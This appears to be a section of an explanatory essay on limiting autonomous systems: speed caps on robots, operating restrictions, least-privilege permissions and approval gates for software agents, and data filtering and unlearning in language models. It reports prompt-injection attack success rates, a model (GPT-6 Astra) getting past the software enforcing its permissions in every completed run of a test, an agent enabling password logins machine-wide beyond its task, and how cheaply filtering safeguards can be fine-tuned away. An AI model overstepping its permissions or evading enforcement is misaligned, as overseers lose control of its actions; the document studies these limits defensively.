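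CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a US government guide to workplace safety, explains that the higher levels work better because they don't depend much on what people do. With autonomous systems, they also work better because they don't depend on recognising the danger, which a guard has to do and the system is often bad at. For example, leaving a road off the map keeps a vehicle from using it, whether or not the system can recognise the danger there.

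### A slow robot and a fast car

The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½ × m × v²

Suppose a delivery robot weighs 50 kg and can't exceed 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. Its kinetic energy is at most ½ × 50 × 1.5², or about 56 joules, the same as a 5 kg bag that has fallen a little over a metre. A 2,000 kg taxi at 15 metres per second has ½ × 2,000 × 15², or 225,000 joules, which is 4,000 times as much.

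The robot could bruise someone or knock over a frail person, but it can bring at most 56 joules to a collision, whether it mistook a child for a shadow or met something nobody anticipated. The earlier calculation of harm rates needed an estimate of how often a system leaves its assumed conditions. The cap doesn't supply that estimate, but it makes the estimate less important, because a collision outside those conditions can't be much worse than one inside them.

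For a car, limiting speed is more effective than limiting mass. If the taxi strikes a 70 kg person and carries them along, the person ends up moving at about 14.5 metres per second. Halving the taxi's mass would lower the person's speed only to 14.0 metres per second, while halving the taxi's speed would lower it to 7.2.

Even a physical cap depends on assumptions. If the robot's brakes fail at the top of a ramp two metres high, it could reach about 6.3 metres per second at the bottom, with about 17 times the maximum energy the cap is supposed to allow. Gearing that holds the wheels when the power fails would prevent this. The cap also doesn't prevent harm that doesn't come from the robot's movement, such as blocking a kerb ramp so that a wheelchair user has to go into the road.

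Adler and Klaes give the example of an industrial robot that works beside people. Limiting the speed and force of its gripper reduces the risk but also the amount of work it does, and they think such limits very often reduce an autonomous system's usefulness too much. The factory could instead slow the robot only when someone is near. This would restore most of the output, but safety would then depend on detecting people.

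### Narrower conditions and simpler methods

A company can also limit where and when its system operates, as Waymo did with weather restrictions after the San Antonio flood. This works best when the boundary is easy to enforce. A fence keeps a robot in a warehouse regardless of what its software does, but a rule against driving in heavy rain depends on a forecast and on someone acting on it.

Restrictions can apply to people too. In another of Adler and Klaes's examples, an infrared camera detects workers by their warmth, which thick clothing might hide, so the operator restricts what workers may wear. The assumption that the camera can detect workers then holds as long as they follow the restriction.

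Another way to limit a system is to use less machine learning in it. In 2022, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) published guidance that includes an objective for developers to justify every aspect of a system's behaviour that relies on techniques such as machine learning. One acceptable justification is that a traditional technique can't do the job. According to the guidance, there is a strong safety argument for using traditional techniques wherever possible, because the newer ones are immature.

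Some of the difference is in error rates. Adler and Klaes report that learned classifiers for common tasks typically misclassify between one case in ten and one in 1,000. The strictest level of the standard for industrial safety functions requires a failure rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 each time the function is needed. Classifiers have improved since 2022, but a written rule also makes clear what is being tested. If the taxi has a reliable depth gauge, "stop if the water is deeper than 15 cm" is one line of code that tests depth, whereas a learned classifier might respond to the water's width instead.

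The ACAS Xu networks replaced a table to save memory, but they are much harder to check than the table was. Where there is enough memory, the table seems the better choice. No such table exists for recognising people in a street, so the taxi still needs a learned component for that.

### Permissions for software agents

A software agent can act only through the files, commands and accounts it has access to, so limiting that access limits what it can do. Security engineers have long followed the rule of *least privilege*, under which each program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that tidies one folder doesn't need permission to delete files elsewhere.

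Relying on a model to limit its own actions works badly. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four language models with real tools and requests containing inserted malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average with one common agent design, and 79.05% with a design that plans first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, because they were better at following complicated instructions.

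*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) moves the decision to approve an action outside the model. The planner submits each proposed action as a structured request. A separate gate checks the request against a policy and, if it passes, issues an approval that works once and only for the exact bytes of that request. An executor then carries out the action. The design also includes an auditor. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

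That second number is a bigger problem than it looks, because if a job takes ten such actions and the refusals are independent, only about 31% of jobs would finish without a refusal. The 7.7% also needs careful interpretation. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real implementation, the overall rate was almost the same, but the results for individual attacks often differed from the benchmark's.

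How much usefulness an agent loses depends on what happens after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that restricts where an agent may send information and helps it find a permitted way to continue. With the restrictions lifted, agents in the comparison completed at least 90% of the work, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. With the restrictions on and one of the two features that help the agent continue removed, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 35.0% or 56.5% of the tasks in a set of 20 office scenarios, depending on which feature was missing. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports a design that completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while an older design lost up to 34%.

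These experiments measure protection against attackers, but the same kinds of limits can also prevent an agent's own mistakes if they are narrow enough. The agent that switched on password logins for a whole machine had been asked to set up one remote account. Restricting it to that account's settings would have prevented the mistake, whereas general permission to edit the login settings would have allowed it.

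A system can also bypass its permissions by getting past the software that enforces them, as GPT-6 Astra did in every completed run of the Zero Energy test. A physical limit such as a weak motor avoids this problem because hacking can't make the motor stronger.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Developers of general-purpose models can try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. With *data filtering*, they remove text on a subject from the training data. With *unlearning*, they train a finished model further to remove information about the subject. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, because a developer can't enforce restrictions on a copy on somebody else's computer.

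O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. They tested the models on harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The strict filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

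The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder form of the test. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and the filtering remained effective. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also broke some of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

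O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in scores on standard tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. But the models weren't very capable, and the team warns that discarding so much text might have effects that these tests don't detect.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody gave it to them. They did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer. A safeguard applied after training, called circuit breaking, made models fail even when given the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. So if a model can search the web, a developer can't argue that it is safe only because it lacks the knowledge to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, which limits how much the model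 adds.

Withstanding ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is also less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering didn't withstand fine-tuning in specialised biology models either. They put the computing cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard at under $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Getting that data may be the main obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless stand-in datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

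### Later results on filtering and unlearning

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless document may contain one revealing sentence. It used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the largest model was still tiny by current standards.

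In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and used some of the discarded documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They took one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. *Loss* is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the right answers, so a larger increase over an unfiltered model means worse performance.

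| Method | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning removed the most medical knowledge, so a developer who tested these models only before release would choose it. But it was also among the easiest methods to undo. A method counts as undone when fine-tuning makes the model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. Undoing suppression during training took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on. Even after considerably more fine-tuning,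 the suppressed model did worse than the filtered model on medical questions.

Filtering seems to be more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to have dangerous scientific knowledge, but not to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that an image generator trained on 1.5 million web images that had all passed a safety filter still produced unsafe pictures 23.1% of the time.

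Filtering also lacks the main advantage of a speed cap, because someone has to identify the unwanted subject first, so it can't remove an ability that nobody has anticipated. Even a well-known ability may not come from a separate body of text that can be removed. If skill at cyberattacks comes largely from general programming skill, a developer would have to give up much of the system's programming skill to remove it.

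### What the limits cost

People buy autonomous systems for their flexibility, and every limit reduces it. The medical experiments show this. A model that knows no medicine is useless to a nurse, and all four methods in the table also damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

Some researchers try to keep the knowledge in the model but control who can use it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model that stores each restricted subject in its own small module, which the developer can switch on or off. One such model approximated five separate models trained on filtered data. A hospital could then use the medical module while the public could not. The developer has to keep the complete model secure, so this method helps little when anyone can download all of it.

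A limit can also move harm elsewhere. If a driverless taxi company suspends service whenever it rains, some of its passengers will drive themselves. If the taxis still have even part of Waymo's reported safety advantage over human drivers when the rain is light, suspending service then would cause more injuries than it prevented, but the additional injuries would not appear in the company's records.

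A limit can also create a hazard. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a road 14 metres wide in the 12 seconds that the lights allow. At 1.5 metres per second, it takes just over nine seconds. If the company lowers the cap to 1 metre per second, the robot's maximum energy falls from 56 joules to 25, but it is still two metres from the kerb when the traffic starts to move. The danger now comes from the energy of the cars, and from a driver or cyclist who swerves to avoid the robot.

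The company could let the robot go faster on crossings. The robot would then have to recognise a crossing, and the company would have to think of other places where moving slowly is dangerous, such as a level crossing or the exit of a car park. Each exception makes the robot more useful but requires some of the foresight that the speed cap was meant to make unnecessary.
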